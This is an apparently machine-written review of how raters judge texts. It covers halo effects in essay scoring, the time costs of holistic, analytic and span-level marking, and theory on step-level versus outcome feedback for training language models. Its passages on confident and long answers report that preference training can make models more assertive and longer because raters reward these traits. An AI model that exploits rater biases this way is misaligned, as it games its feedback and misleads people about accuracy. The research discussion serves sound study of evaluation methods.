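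Using separate raters therefore reduced the correlations, but most of the overlap remained, and random error hides some of it. To estimate a correlation without that error, one divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Two specialists' marks correlated at 0.50 for organisation and 0.47 for voice, so by the Spearman–Brown formula the sums of two marks had reliabilities of 0.67 and 0.64. The corrected correlation between organisation and voice is 0.63 / √(0.67 × 0.64), or about 0.96. The same calculation gives only about 0.61 for development and conventions.

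Lai and colleagues reached similar figures with a statistical model of the specialists' marks and a sixth group's overall marks. They concluded that although the rubric had four criteria, raters could distinguish at best two things, conventions and general writing ability, and even these correlated at 0.85.

This does not prove that the rest of the overlap is true halo. A rater who marks only organisation still reads the whole essay, and good spelling may make the organisation seem better. Giving each criterion to a different rater removes the effect of one person's impression of an essay, but if good spelling impresses every rater in the same way, their marks will still correlate.

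Another of the researchers' models included a common influence on all the marks in each condition, intended to represent halo. This influence appeared even when different people gave the marks, and it correlated at 0.91 between the two conditions. Lai and colleagues found this odd. The influence may reflect an impression that all the raters shared, or it may include some real differences in quality.

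A cheaper remedy is to have the same rater mark every text on one criterion before moving to the next criterion. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure to assess the written submission of an admissions application* cites earlier research in which this reduced halo. For model judges, the nearest equivalent is Sunkavalli's separate call for each criterion, which also reduced halo.

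### Which mark comes first

Examiners who want both an overall mark and separate ones have to decide on an order. Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic* *Scores*, compared the possibilities on 257 papers by American pupils in grades six to eight. Some raters gave the overall mark first and some gave it last. Three months later, other raters gave only an overall mark or only separate marks. These are some of the average marks on the six-point scale:

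| Mark | Separate marks first | Overall mark first | Only one kind of mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Ideas | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Organisation | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.61 |
| Conventions | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

Raters who gave both an overall mark and marks for each criterion matched the overall marks of raters who gave only an overall mark, but only when they gave the overall mark first. Singer and LeMahieu therefore recommend that order. They suggest that raters who go through the criteria one by one keep looking for evidence of merit, find more of it each time, and give borderline papers the benefit of the doubt. Marks for conventions did not change with the order, presumably because raters judge conventions mainly by noticing errors.

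The table also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the six raters in the separate-first condition may have happened to be generous. That would produce most of the pattern. Raters who gave only separate marks also started with them, yet their marks were as low as those of the overall-first group, so starting with separate marks can't be what raised the marks for ideas and organisation. The researchers' statistical tests treated the 257 papers as the sample, so they did not allow for the small number of raters.

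Equal averages are also weak evidence that two kinds of mark are independent, since marks with the same average can still be closely correlated. One rater who gave the overall mark first recalled, "I had to remind myself that the scores did not have to match." If halo comes from a general impression, asking for an overall mark first may protect that mark while worsening the halo in the others.

Kim tested whether the order in which raters score criteria affects the scores. Eleven newly trained Korean raters marked 30 essays by Asian learners of English for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. They marked every essay three times, taking the criteria in that order, in reverse and in random order, with at least a week between sessions. A computer showed them one criterion at a time and did not let them go back.

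Kim concludes that random order slightly reduced halo, perhaps because similar criteria, such as content and organisation, were next to each other less often. The main evidence is that the average marks for the four criteria differed more clearly in random order. But this measures halo only indirectly, because a rater who always gave organisation one point less than content would produce clearly different averages even though one mark completely determined the other.

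More direct measures changed very little with the order. The average correlation between criteria was 0.76 in the standard order, 0.79 in reverse and 0.74 in random order. The marks each essay received varied more in the standard order than in random order. Two raters showed signs of halo in all three orders, so the choice of rater may matter more than the order.

### How a rubric can produce halo

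Rubrics are usually grids with the same number of levels for every criterion. Humphry and Heldsinger found that this layout can produce what looks like halo. In Western Australia's state writing test, about 200 raters a year marked stories by some 87,000 pupils on nine criteria, most of them on a scale from 0 to 7. The totals bunched around 9, 18 and 27 because so many pupils got nearly all 1s, nearly all 2s or nearly all 3s. For about 55% of pupils, at least seven of the nine marks were the same.

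One of the nine criteria was an overall mark, and the researchers first suspected that it was influencing the others. They had 27 raters mark 632 scripts, with each rater judging only one criterion, so nine people marked each script. The pattern persisted. Using separate raters did reduce the correlations in Lai and colleagues' study, but most of the overlap remained in both studies.

The researchers then found that some descriptions overlapped. A story reached level 2 for form if it had a beginning and a complication, and level 2 for organisation if it had two or more connected ideas. A story that meets the first almost has to meet the second. Rewriting such descriptions helped only modestly in a trial with 300 scripts.

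Giving the criteria different numbers of levels removed the bunching. The test's designers compared about 100 scripts and gave each criterion as many levels as they could tell apart, such as seven for vocabulary and three for paragraphing. Humphry and Heldsinger argue that raters given too many levels have to invent distinctions and fall back on a general judgment or a repeated number, while raters given too few cannot record differences they see. The bunching had appeared five years in a row before the change, and it was absent in all three years reported afterward.

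However, smooth totals do not show that raters had begun to judge the criteria separately. On the old grid, a rater who goes only by general impression gives 2 for everything or 3 for everything, so the total jumps from 18 to 27. On the new rubric, a slightly better impression might raise vocabulary from 3 to 4 and leave paragraphing at 1, so the totals would rise smoothly even with a complete halo effect. Humphry and Heldsinger also rely on raters' comments and a close examination of the marks, which are better evidence of separate judgments.

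The reliability figures suggest a real but partial improvement. The rubric's internal reliability, which is high when a pupil's marks rise and fall together, fell from 0.96 to 0.94. By the Spearman–Brown formula, nine interchangeable criteria would have a reliability of 0.96 if they correlated at about 0.73, and the new rubric's ten would have a reliability of 0.94 if they correlated at about 0.61. Some of the remaining correlation is true halo, because the test covered several school years and older children tend to write better in every respect.

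Developers can infer that a form with five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, may encourage raters to repeat one number. Changing the form costs much less than hiring a separate rater for each criterion, but none of these studies tested such a change on model output.

### Features that colour other marks

Halo can come from a single feature that affects the marks for everything else, as well as from a vague general impression. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) tried to identify such features in short stories by sixth-graders learning English. Two hundred trainee teachers each marked four stories on nine criteria. The researchers used two experts' marks for all nine criteria to predict the trainees' marks for each one. If trainees judged grammar by itself, only the experts' grammar marks should help predict the trainees' grammar marks.

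The figures below show how much a trainee's mark rose, in standard deviations, when the expert mark for a feature rose by one standard deviation and the other expert marks stayed the same.

| Trainees' mark for | Effect of that feature | Effect of vocabulary | Effect of spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.40 | – | 0.28 |
| Spelling | 0.39 | 0.26 | – |
| Punctuation | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
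| Complexity of grammar | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Correctness of grammar | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Communicative effect | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Vocabulary and spelling each influenced seven of the other eight criteria. In the last three rows, the feature trainees were supposed to judge had no statistically significant effect of its own. For example, their marks for correct grammar depended more on spelling and vocabulary than on grammar.

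This kind of halo changes the totals. Vocabulary's effects on all nine marks add up to about 2.1, and only 0.4 of that comes through the mark for vocabulary itself. A rubric that appears to give vocabulary one ninth of the weight would in practice give it far more.

Some of these effects may not be errors. Expert marks are imperfect. If the experts missed some grammatical weaknesses in badly spelled stories, spelling would seem to influence the trainees' grammar marks even when the trainees judged grammar correctly. More than three quarters of the trainees had never assessed English texts before. The trainees had also given each story an overall mark first, which may have encouraged a halo effect.

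Experiments that change only one feature of a text avoid the first problem. Trüb and colleagues summarise several. Rezaei and Lovorn found in 2010 that raters gave good content marks to a well-spelled, grammatical text that did not address the question, even when they used a rubric. They gave low content marks to a text that addressed it but contained many errors. Jansen and colleagues found in 2021 that better spelling raised the marks for five other criteria, including support of arguments. These experiments show cause and effect more convincingly, but each used only a few texts.

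### What sways an overall mark

If separate marks partly repeat an overall impression, what shapes that impression matters for both methods. Sarah Freedman, a writing researcher at Stanford, studied this question in 1979 using 32 student papers. According to Haswell and Elliot, she had the papers rewritten to be strong or weak in content, organisation, mechanics and sentence structure. Teachers from Stanford's first-year writing programme then gave each version an overall mark on a four-point scale.

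Papers with strong content scored 1.06 points higher on average than papers with weak content, which is more than a third of the three-point range of a four-point scale. Mechanics changed the score by about half a point and sentence structure by about a quarter of a point, and both effects depended on how well the paper was organised.

This is reassuring for supporters of holistic scoring, since most people would want an overall mark to reflect content. But the size of each effect depends on how strong or weak the rewritten versions were. For example, adding hundreds of spelling mistakes to a paper would give a different estimate of how much teachers care about spelling than adding a few.

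A 1977 study by Ellen Nold and Freedman is less reassuring. They took two timed essays from each of 22 Stanford first-year students and looked for features that predicted the overall marks. Essay length explained 20% of the variation in marks, a correlation of about 0.45. No other feature in Haswell and Elliot's summary added more than 4%.

The two results are compatible, because a student with more to say usually writes more. Length may have predicted the marks because longer essays tended to have better-developed ideas, not because teachers rewarded extra words. The researchers did not lengthen any essay while keeping its content the same, so their results don't show which explanation is right. The 20% is also a rough estimate, because there were only 22 writers.

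A feature can affect marks only if it varies from text to text. Nold and Freedman left spelling and mechanics out of their analysis because Stanford students made few such errors, whereas the sixth-graders in Trüb and colleagues' study made many. Language models rarely misspell words, so people rating their output are probably influenced more by other features, such as length, layout and tone.

### Confident and long answers

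In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo tested how a response's tone affects people's judgments of it. They instructed language models to write more or less assertively, then had crowd workers judge the responses for overall quality and for particular kinds of error, including false statements. The researchers also checked responses themselves. The workers were less likely than the researchers to notice factual errors in assertive responses.

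This closely resembles the halo effect in essays, because a confident tone makes the facts seem more accurate. The comparison with the researchers' own checks matters because assertive responses might really have contained fewer errors. The conclusion depends on those checks being accurate, just as the essay studies depend on the expert marks.

The experiment also suggests that asking about specific errors is not enough to prevent halo effects. The workers were answering a narrow, factual question, and the tone still influenced them. Overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors, so a developer who relied on them might not learn that a response was false. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

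Length affects preferences between model responses as well. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that much of the improvement in reward during preference training came from longer responses. They reproduced most of the gains from ordinary preference training by rewarding length alone. A language model judged those gains, so the result is stronger evidence about reward models and automatic judges than about people.

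Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang studied people's choices more directly in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. Their method adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, the probability that a user prefers answer A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B) + c·d))),

where S is the strength of the model that wrote the answer, d is the relative difference in length, and c is the effect of length that the researchers estimate from the votes. If two models are equally strong, c is 0.25 and A is longer by one unit of d, users should choose A about 56% of the time. The researchers found that length had a larger effect than headings, lists or bold text, and that allowing for style changed the ranking of the models.

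Adjusting for length is difficult for the same reason that separating true halo from illusory halo is. Some long answers are better because they contain more useful information, and a model that consistently writes such answers may lose credit for that information. To find out how much users value length for its own sake, researchers would have to compare answers that give the same information in different numbers of words.

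### Do highlighted spans escape halo?

Nobody appears to have tested whether marking spans reduces the halo effect. None of the essay experiments asked raters to highlight errors. Hosking and colleagues asked raters whether a response contained each kind of error, but not where.

Span-level feedback should give some protection against the halo effect, because a rater who has to point to a false sentence cannot lower the mark for accuracy just because the response is badly organised. In the essay studies, the marks closest to error counting were those for conventions. They contributed least to the halo that Lai and colleagues found, and they did not change with the scoring order in Singer and LeMahieu's study. A second person can also check the highlights.

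But a general impression could still affect which errors a rater notices. A rater who trusts a fluent response may read it less carefully, or accept a doubtful claim that would have seemed false in a clumsy one. Highlighting protects better against false accusations than against missed errors, because a missed error leaves nothing to check. Repeated annotation of translations showed that raters overlook many errors when they mark spans, and halo could contribute to many of these omissions. Even the trainees' spelling marks, which should depend on visible mistakes, reflected the quality of the vocabulary.

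The instructions can also link the scores for different categories, as an essay rubric's grid can. Wu and colleagues' raters skipped the facts in irrelevant text, so the number of factual errors they marked depended partly on what they considered relevant.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would plant the same factual errors in two versions of a response, one confident and well organised, the other hesitant and clumsy. Some raters would highlight errors, others would give separate marks for accuracy and organisation, and no rater would see both versions. If highlighting avoids the halo effect but separate marks do not, the raters who highlight should find the planted errors equally often in both versions, while the accuracy marks should differ between versions.

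## What each kind of judgment costs in rater time

Essay examiners have long considered detailed marking slow. In two experiments with language models, however, raters marked errors about as quickly as they compared whole responses. Both findings can be true, because a rater comparing responses has to read at least two long ones, and often the documents behind them, before choosing. If reading takes most of the time, marking faults along the way adds little. By contrast, an examiner can read a short essay and give it one mark in about a minute, so adding several more marks can multiply the time.

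The experiments with language models also measured cost per question or per training pair, which makes span-level feedback look cheaper than it is.

### Minutes per essay

Bauer (1982) timed nine teaching assistants at the University of Illinois as they marked 118 descriptive essays for *The Reliabilities and The Cost-Efficiencies of Three Methods of Assessment*. Three gave each essay an overall mark on a four-point scale, and three used a version of the Diederich scale. The other three used primary trait scoring, marking each essay on how well it did the main thing its task required.

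| Method | Minutes per essay | Reliability, one rater | Reliability, three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mark | 0.96 | 0.811 | 0.928 |
| Primary trait | 1.08 | 0.633 | 0.838 |
| Diederich scale | 4.14 | 0.874 | 0.954 |

Bauer concluded that analytic marking was the most reliable method and holistic marking the most cost-efficient. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two holistic markings would reach a reliability of 0.90 in 1.92 minutes, which is more reliable than one analytic marking and takes less than half the time.

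The holistic raters agreed with their own earlier marks at only 0.733, which is odd because raters normally agree with themselves at least as well as with other people. If a single holistic mark really had a reliability of 0.733, it would take three pooled marks to beat the analytic marking. Those three would reach 0.89 in 2.88 minutes, which is still less rater time than the analytic marking takes.

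Hudson and Veal (1981), in *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Indirect Measures of Writing*, compared scoring costs in a project with 24 high schools in the US state of Georgia. They too found holistic scoring the most economical and analytic scoring the most expensive. Counting mechanical errors, the method in the study closest to span-level feedback, evidently cost less than analytic scoring, which marks several criteria.

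The available timing for comparative judgement comes from No More Marking, a company that runs such assessments. Its *How long does it take to assess one class's essays* estimates that a teacher needs five hours to mark thirty essays traditionally and two and a half hours to assess them by comparison. The company recommends ten comparisons per essay. If that means 300 comparisons for the class, each essay appears in twenty and each comparison takes thirty seconds. Thirty seconds is too short to read two new essays properly, but a teacher who has already seen both several times doesn't need to reread them in full.

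The time saved by comparative judgement depends on the company's assumption that ordinary marking takes ten minutes per essay. At the speed of Bauer's holistic raters, one rater would take about half an hour to mark thirty essays, and five raters could each mark the whole class in a combined 2.4 hours. Comparative judgement is therefore quicker than careful marking with a detailed scheme, but probably not than pooling several raters' holistic marks.

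### Seconds per translation

Kocmi and colleagues timed full error marking (MQM) and Error Span Annotation (ESA), their simpler method without error categories. The median time per paragraph was 38 seconds for MQM and 29 for ESA. The average of the annotators' individual medians was 49 seconds for MQM and 34 for ESA. The researchers used medians because annotators took breaks of up to several hours without stopping the clock.

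They had no timing data for raters who gave only an overall score. They estimate that full error marking can cost up to ten times as much per segment, partly because trained experts can charge twice as much. At double the rate, marking would have to take five times as long to cost ten times as much. An overall score would then have to take less than eight seconds, including the time to read the paragraph in two languages, so ten times is probably too high for texts of this length.

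Even the annotators who used the full method marked only about one error for every two paragraphs, so they must have spent most of their 38 seconds reading and checking. The translation conference's own annotators marked far more errors and presumably took longer. The time that marking adds therefore depends on how many errors there are and how thoroughly raters look for them.

Annotators also marked fewer errors with the simpler method. To test attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. Annotators marked the damaged words 76% of the time with full error marking and 56% with the simpler method. But those using the simpler method scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for full marking. Some had apparently noticed the damage and lowered the score without highlighting anything. This does little harm when the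 scores are only used to rank translation systems, but highlights used as training data would leave out many of the errors.

The best evidence that reading takes up most of a rater's time comes from *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), in which expert annotators checked and corrected existing error marks. When an automatic system had supplied the marks, this took only 12% less time than marking from scratch for Chinese-to-English translation, and 2% less for English-to-German. The experts still had to read the original and the translation and decide whether each mark was right.

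### Six minutes for one answer or for four

In the question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues, marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question. But raters who compared answers read four of them and judged all six pairs, while raters who marked errors worked on only one. The result looks different for each unit of cost:

| Time per | Marking errors | Comparing answers |
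|---|---|---|
| Question | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Answer | 6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Training label | about 50 seconds | about 70 seconds |

The last row gives the total time for the 2,853 training questions divided by the number of labels that came directly from raters. There were 20,449 labels on sentences and sub-sentences, or 14,981 preferences after the researchers dropped ties. A label on one clause doesn't carry the same information as a choice between two answers, so this row can't show which method makes better use of rater time.

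Most preference data comes from comparing two responses, not four. The time needed to compare two depends on how much of the six minutes raters spent reading the question and its Wikipedia passages, which both tasks required. If reading took two minutes, the remaining four would cover four answers at one minute each, so comparing two answers would take four minutes and marking one would take 50% longer. The relative difference shrinks as background reading takes more of the time. If reading took four minutes, comparing two answers would take five minutes and marking one would take only 20% longer.

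The six minutes of marking also included work that a developer could leave out. Raters chose from five error types for each span, pointed to evidence in the passages, labeled missing information as an answer, major background or minor background, and rewrote the answer. The researchers later merged the five types into two. But raters in both tasks had a human-written answer to consult. Wu and colleagues say that marking shouldn't require one in practice, but raters might be slower without it.

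### Thirty-six extra seconds

The experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues is a better test of how much time marking adds, because raters read two responses whether or not they marked them. Comparing the responses took 419 seconds on average, and both comparing and marking them took 455, or 9% longer. In Bauer's study, analytic marking added 191 seconds per essay, an increase of more than 300%. Adding 191 seconds to a 419-second comparison would increase the time by only 46%.

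Still, 36 seconds is surprisingly little, since annotators highlighted about ten spans per pair and ticked nearly four reasons for each, which must have taken longer. Presumably marking replaced some of the thinking a comparison requires, so annotators who had already recorded each response's faults could choose between the responses quickly. CH-Wang and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Omar Zaidan and colleagues, which also found that writing down the reasons for a judgment added little work.

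Their larger claim is that the method is more than nine times as fast per training pair. A comparison gives one pair. With marking, two responses give the same pair plus one for each disliked span, or 1 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 10.4 pairs on average, so each pair takes 44 seconds of human time instead of 419. But in 9.4 of the 10.4 pairs, a language model wrote the supposedly better version, and nobody checked whether it was better. The researchers caution against simply counting pairs, and in their results most of the extra pairs made little difference to the model.

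The gain from 9% more annotation time should be measured against the model trained on ordinary preferences, which needed no marks and had an Elo rating of 1465. The paper instead reports a rise from 1612 to 1634, but the model rated 1612 had learned from full rewrites, which depended on the same marks and the same human time.

Dropping the comparison might make the method faster. If marking one response takes half as long as marking and comparing two, it would take about 230 seconds, compared with 419 for an ordinary preference judgment. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest testing single-response marking, and also asking annotators to mark only the one or two spans they feel most strongly about. People might read less carefully, though, when they don't have to choose between two responses.

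### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose an examiner has four minutes of reading time for each essay, and one reader needs a minute to form an impression. If a single impression mark has a reliability of 0.53, as in the British study by Britton and colleagues, four pooled marks will have a reliability of 0.82 by the Spearman–Brown formula. A single detailed marking that uses all four minutes would need a reliability of 0.82 to do as well.

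The same formula shows how reliable a detailed marking has to be at other speeds:

| Time for detailed marking | Reliability it needs |
|---|---|
| 9% longer | 0.55 |
| 30% longer | 0.59 |
| Twice as long | 0.69 |
| Four times as long | 0.82 |

(The first two rows are approximate, because in practice a developer would give a second quick reading to only some of the texts.)

An analytic total is usually about as reliable as an overall mark, so it would be a poor way to rank texts if it took four times as much rater time. If it took only 9% more, even a small gain in reliability would justify the extra time.

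A developer comparing groups of texts may not even need several readings of each one. Haswell and Elliot recount that in 1966 Diederich told schools they could measure progress between grades in a single weekend by having teachers sort a random sample of papers into high, medium and low piles. He accepted that these judgments were too unreliable for individual pupils, but the errors would largely average out over a whole grade. By the same reasoning, quick judgments of many responses should be enough to tell which of two models is better.

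This calculation leaves out the diagnostic value of detailed judgments. Four impressions can establish that an essay is weak, but a teacher who wants to know why will have to read it again. Suppose a quick judgment takes q minutes, a detailed one takes d, and a share f of texts later needs detail. Judging everything quickly first then takes an average of q + f·d minutes per text, while judging everything in detail from the start takes d. Starting with quick judgments takes less time only if f is below 1 − q/d.

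With Bauer's times, that limit is 1 − 0.96/4.14, or 77%, so an examiner should begin with overall marks unless more than about three-quarters of the essays need a diagnosis. With the times from CH-Wang and colleagues, it is 1 − 419/455, or 8%, so anyone already collecting careful comparisons should ask raters to mark spans at the same time if they expect to need reasons for more than about 8% of the comparisons.

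Hudson and Veal recommended that schools give overall marks to every paper and analytic marks to some. At Bauer's speeds, two overall marks for each of 1,000 essays and analytic marks for 100 of them would take about 39 hours, compared with 69 hours for analytic marks for all 1,000. A developer could use the same plan to find a model's most common faults. But training on marked errors requires marks on every response in the training set.

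### Wages, training and error categories

Wu and colleagues paid crowd workers an average of $1.65 per question for either task, or $16.50 an hour, so error marks for all 3,353 questions cost about $5,500. At that wage, the extra 36 seconds in the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues would cost about 17 cents per pair. For specialists paid ten times as much, the extra time would cost $1.65 per pair, which is still a 9% increase.

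Wages matter more when only one method needs experts. Kocmi and colleagues paid the professionals who marked errors twice the hourly rate of the people who used the simpler method. Based on median times, the simpler method took about a quarter less time and cost more than 60% less. They add that trained experts may not be available for some languages.

Each additional rater needs training, which can add substantially to the total time on small projects. If Bauer's raters each needed two hours of training, one analytic rater would need 10.1 hours to train and mark all 118 essays. Two holistic raters would need 7.8 hours between them, but four would need 15.6, more than the analytic rater. On thousands of essays, two hours of training would hardly affect the total. Some projects require far more training, such as the German essay study, which gave each rater about 80 hours.

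Selecting and supervising raters takes time too. Wu and colleagues chose their fifteen raters by manually reviewing about 70 attempts at a five-question qualification test. At six minutes a question, the candidates would have spent 35 hours on the test, about a tenth of the time the error marking took. The researchers also had to send raters feedback throughout the project.

Span-level feedback with categories also takes time to set up, because someone has to decide what the categories should be. CH-Wang and colleagues based theirs on a pilot study of 100 responses to 50 questions. If all three annotators read every response at the speed of the main study, the pilot took about 19 hours of their combined time. The 277 responses in the main dataset would take one annotator about 17.5 hours. Writing out the reasons and sorting them into categories would have added to the pilot's total. A larger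 dataset would spread this time over more responses, but the researchers expect other uses, such as tutoring, therapy or writing code, to need new categories.

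## Does more detailed feedback train a better model?

Detailed feedback contains more information than one verdict on the whole output, but a training algorithm can often identify the good steps by comparing many verdicts. The extra detail should matter most when outputs are long and nearly all fail, because the verdicts are then almost all the same. Experiments with human-marked errors have been encouraging, but the best-known ones changed too many things at once to show that marking the location of errors caused the improvement. When translation researchers removed the locations but kept the rest of the information, the result hardly changed.

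### Bits per verdict

Suppose a model writes a solution in ten steps. A pass-or-fail verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit of information. If the solution fails, a rater can also mark which of the ten steps contains the first mistake, which adds at most log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits.

A predictable pass-or-fail verdict carries little information. If a share p of solutions pass, the average verdict carries −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of the ten steps, its location adds an average of 3.3 × (1 − p) bits.

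| Solutions that pass | Verdict | Location of first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.66 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 3.29 bits |

When only 1% of solutions pass, the location of a mistake carries about forty times as much information as the pass/fail verdict. This fits Lightman and colleagues' view that locating mistakes helps mainly on hard problems. When 99% pass, the model learns little from either kind of feedback, and the developer should probably find harder problems.

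However, the number of bits in the feedback is only an upper limit on what a model can learn from it. Raters' careless mistakes also add bits, and a step label may only repeat what the algorithm could have inferred from other verdicts.

### Recovering the steps from the totals

Suppose each solution uses two of the steps A, B and C, and a rater gives each solution only a total score. The solution with A and B scores 1, the one with A and C scores 2, and the one with B and C scores 1. The only step values that add up to these totals are 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so the developer can work out the value of every step even though nobody rated the steps individually.

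Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that a similar method works much more generally. It looks for step rewards whose sums come closest to the observed totals, then trains the model as if a person had supplied those rewards. For responses of H steps, the error in predicting a new model's average total is at most about

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n),

where n is the number of scored responses, N is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a given step in a given situation and how often the data contain that step in that situation.

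To keep the error constant, the amount of data n has to grow with the cube of the response length H, so a response twice as long needs eight times as much data. That is a large increase, but far smaller than if the requirement doubled with every added step. Jia and colleagues conclude that if process supervision works better in practice, the likely cause is a weakness in the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes.

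The result is surprising because errors could cancel. A reward function might score the first half of a response one point too high and the second half one point too low, and still predict the total correctly. But if many responses reach the same situation halfway through by different routes and then continue differently, the two errors won't always occur in the same response. Some predicted totals will then be wrong, and the fitting will correct the rewards.

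This argument relies on different responses passing through the same situations, which makes its relevance to language models doubtful. When a model writes one token at a time, the situation is the whole text so far, so two responses never share a situation after they first differ. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes the ratio for the entire response. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees very little because this ratio can become very large. If the new model is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to choose each token of a particular response, the ratio is 2.6 after ten tokens and about 13,800 after a hundred.

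### Early mistakes and late verdicts

Verdicts on long solutions can also be uninformative because later mistakes hide whether an earlier step was right. Suppose that one wrong step ruins a solution and that the model gets each step right 90% of the time. If ten more steps follow, the solution passes 35% of the time when the earlier step was right and never when it was wrong, so a developer can tell whether the step was right after a modest number of attempts. If a hundred more steps follow, a solution in which the step was right passes only once in about 38,000 attempts, so nearly every verdict is "fail" either way.

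Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proved a general version of this. After each step, some of the difference between the consequences of a good earlier step and a bad one disappears, because both can lead to the same next situation. If at most a fraction η of the difference survives each step, a developer who wants to judge a step with k more steps after it needs at least

(1 − ε)² / (η^k · Δ²)

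verdicts. Δ² measures how different the good and bad versions are immediately after the step, and ε is the accepted risk of error. If η is 0.9 and Δ² is 0.1, and we leave out the factor (1 − ε)², which is between a quarter and 1, the requirement grows as follows:

| Steps still to come | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 29 |
| 50 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 380,000 |
| 200 | 14 billion |

With these values, a million verdicts are enough to judge steps up to about 110 from the end, and a second million adds fewer than seven steps to that range. Emadi calls this limit the critical horizon.

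A few intermediate checks reduce this requirement, because a step then needs to affect only the next check, not the final answer. With three evenly spaced checks in a hundred-step solution, no step is more than 25 steps from a check, and the requirement for the earliest step falls from about 380,000 to about 140. So even where this theory favours process supervision, a developer may not need to label every step.

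Emadi confirmed the predicted decay in simulated chains built to have a known η. The experiments with language models tested other predictions, so they do not show how quickly the signal fades in real reasoning. The rate matters because an η of 0.7 instead of 0.9 would shorten the critical horizon from about 110 steps to 32.

### Why the two theorems can both be true

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions. Emadi points out that in long processes where any step can fail, coverage worsens exponentially with length, and the guarantee that Jia and colleagues proved becomes too weak to be useful.

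The two papers also use "step label" to mean different things. For Jia and colleagues, step rewards add up to the total, so a point earned in the first step still counts as one point at the end, however many steps follow. In Emadi's model, the verdict depends only on the final situation, so an early step can affect it only through what happens afterwards. A mathematical solution judged by its final answer is more like Emadi's case. An essay or a summary is more like Jia and colleagues' case, because a good paragraph keeps its value even if a later one is bad.

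But Emadi's bound applies to tests that use only the verdicts, and a reward model is also trained on the text of the solutions. It might learn to recognise a kind of mistake near the end of solutions, where verdicts are informative, and then detect the same kind near the beginning. The outcome reward model that learned to judge steps for Uesato and colleagues may have done something similar. Neither theorem shows how well this would carry over to solutions with hundreds of steps.

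Outcome feedback can be inadequate even when a task has few steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) is a sequel about online training, in which the model generates new responses as it learns. It proves that outcome feedback is enough when coverage is good, and the number of attempts needed again grows with H³. It also constructs a two-step problem whose reward depends on d features. The number of attempts needed grows with d² if the model receives a reward for each step, but exponentially with d if it receives only the total. Doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the attempts needed in the first case and squares them in the second.

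In RLHF, developers usually fit a reward model and then train against it. Chen and colleagues also show that, in their online setting, an algorithm that fits the reward model separately can get stuck. It explores only where the mistaken reward model predicts high reward, so it never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. Their own algorithm instead fits the rewards and the predicted future rewards together. The failure is a worst case, but more verdicts of the same kind would not fix it.

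### Thumbs up for each segment

Whether extra detail helps can also depend on the rating scale. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each attempt at a task into m equal segments and compare two kinds of feedback. With sum feedback, the learner receives each segment's total reward, x. With binary feedback, it receives a thumbs up with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and a thumbs down otherwise.

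Dividing a response into more segments hardly helps with sum feedback, but it can greatly speed up learning with binary feedback, because the chance of a thumbs up levels off near 100% as the response improves. A response worth 6 points gets a thumbs up 99.8% of the time and a response worth 7 gets one 99.9% of the time, so a learner would need a very large number of ratings to notice the difference. If the extra point comes from a segment that is worth 0 in one response and 1 in the other, and that segment is rated separately, it gets a thumbs up 50% of the time in the first response and 73% in the second. A total score doesn't level off, so the extra point is as easy to notice in the total as in a score for the segment alone.

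Du and colleagues prove a bound on the learner's total shortfall that contains the factor exp(H·r / 2m), where r is the largest possible reward for a step. If H·r is 10, the factor is 148 for one segment, 12 for two and 2.7 for five, so most of the benefit comes from the first few divisions. They also prove a lower bound, which shows that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size.

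By inference, extra detail should improve thumbs-up ratings of a chatbot's replies more than it improves preferences between whole responses. When a rater compares the responses worth 6 and 7 points directly, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance of choosing the better one, the same as for the isolated segment. Comparison loses this advantage when the two responses are far apart in quality.

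### Step rewards without step labels

Researchers often call a reward dense if it arrives many times during a response. Dense rewards do not require people to label each part of the response. In the toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues, a reward arrived after every sentence, but no rater labeled individual sentences. Jia and colleagues extend their method to preferences between whole responses. The developer uses the Bradley–Terry formula to find step rewards whose sums best explain which response people chose. This produces a reward for every step from one human choice per pair of responses.

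Jia and colleagues also examine automatic step labels, which developers make by counting how often a model can finish a solution correctly from each step. They prove that the right reward for a step is the change in this chance of success, known as the advantage, and that using the chance itself can go wrong. Suppose that a model starts a problem with a 40% chance of success, and compare two three-step solutions:

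| Solution | Chance of success after each step | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in failure | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Ends in success | 0.3, 0.4, 1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

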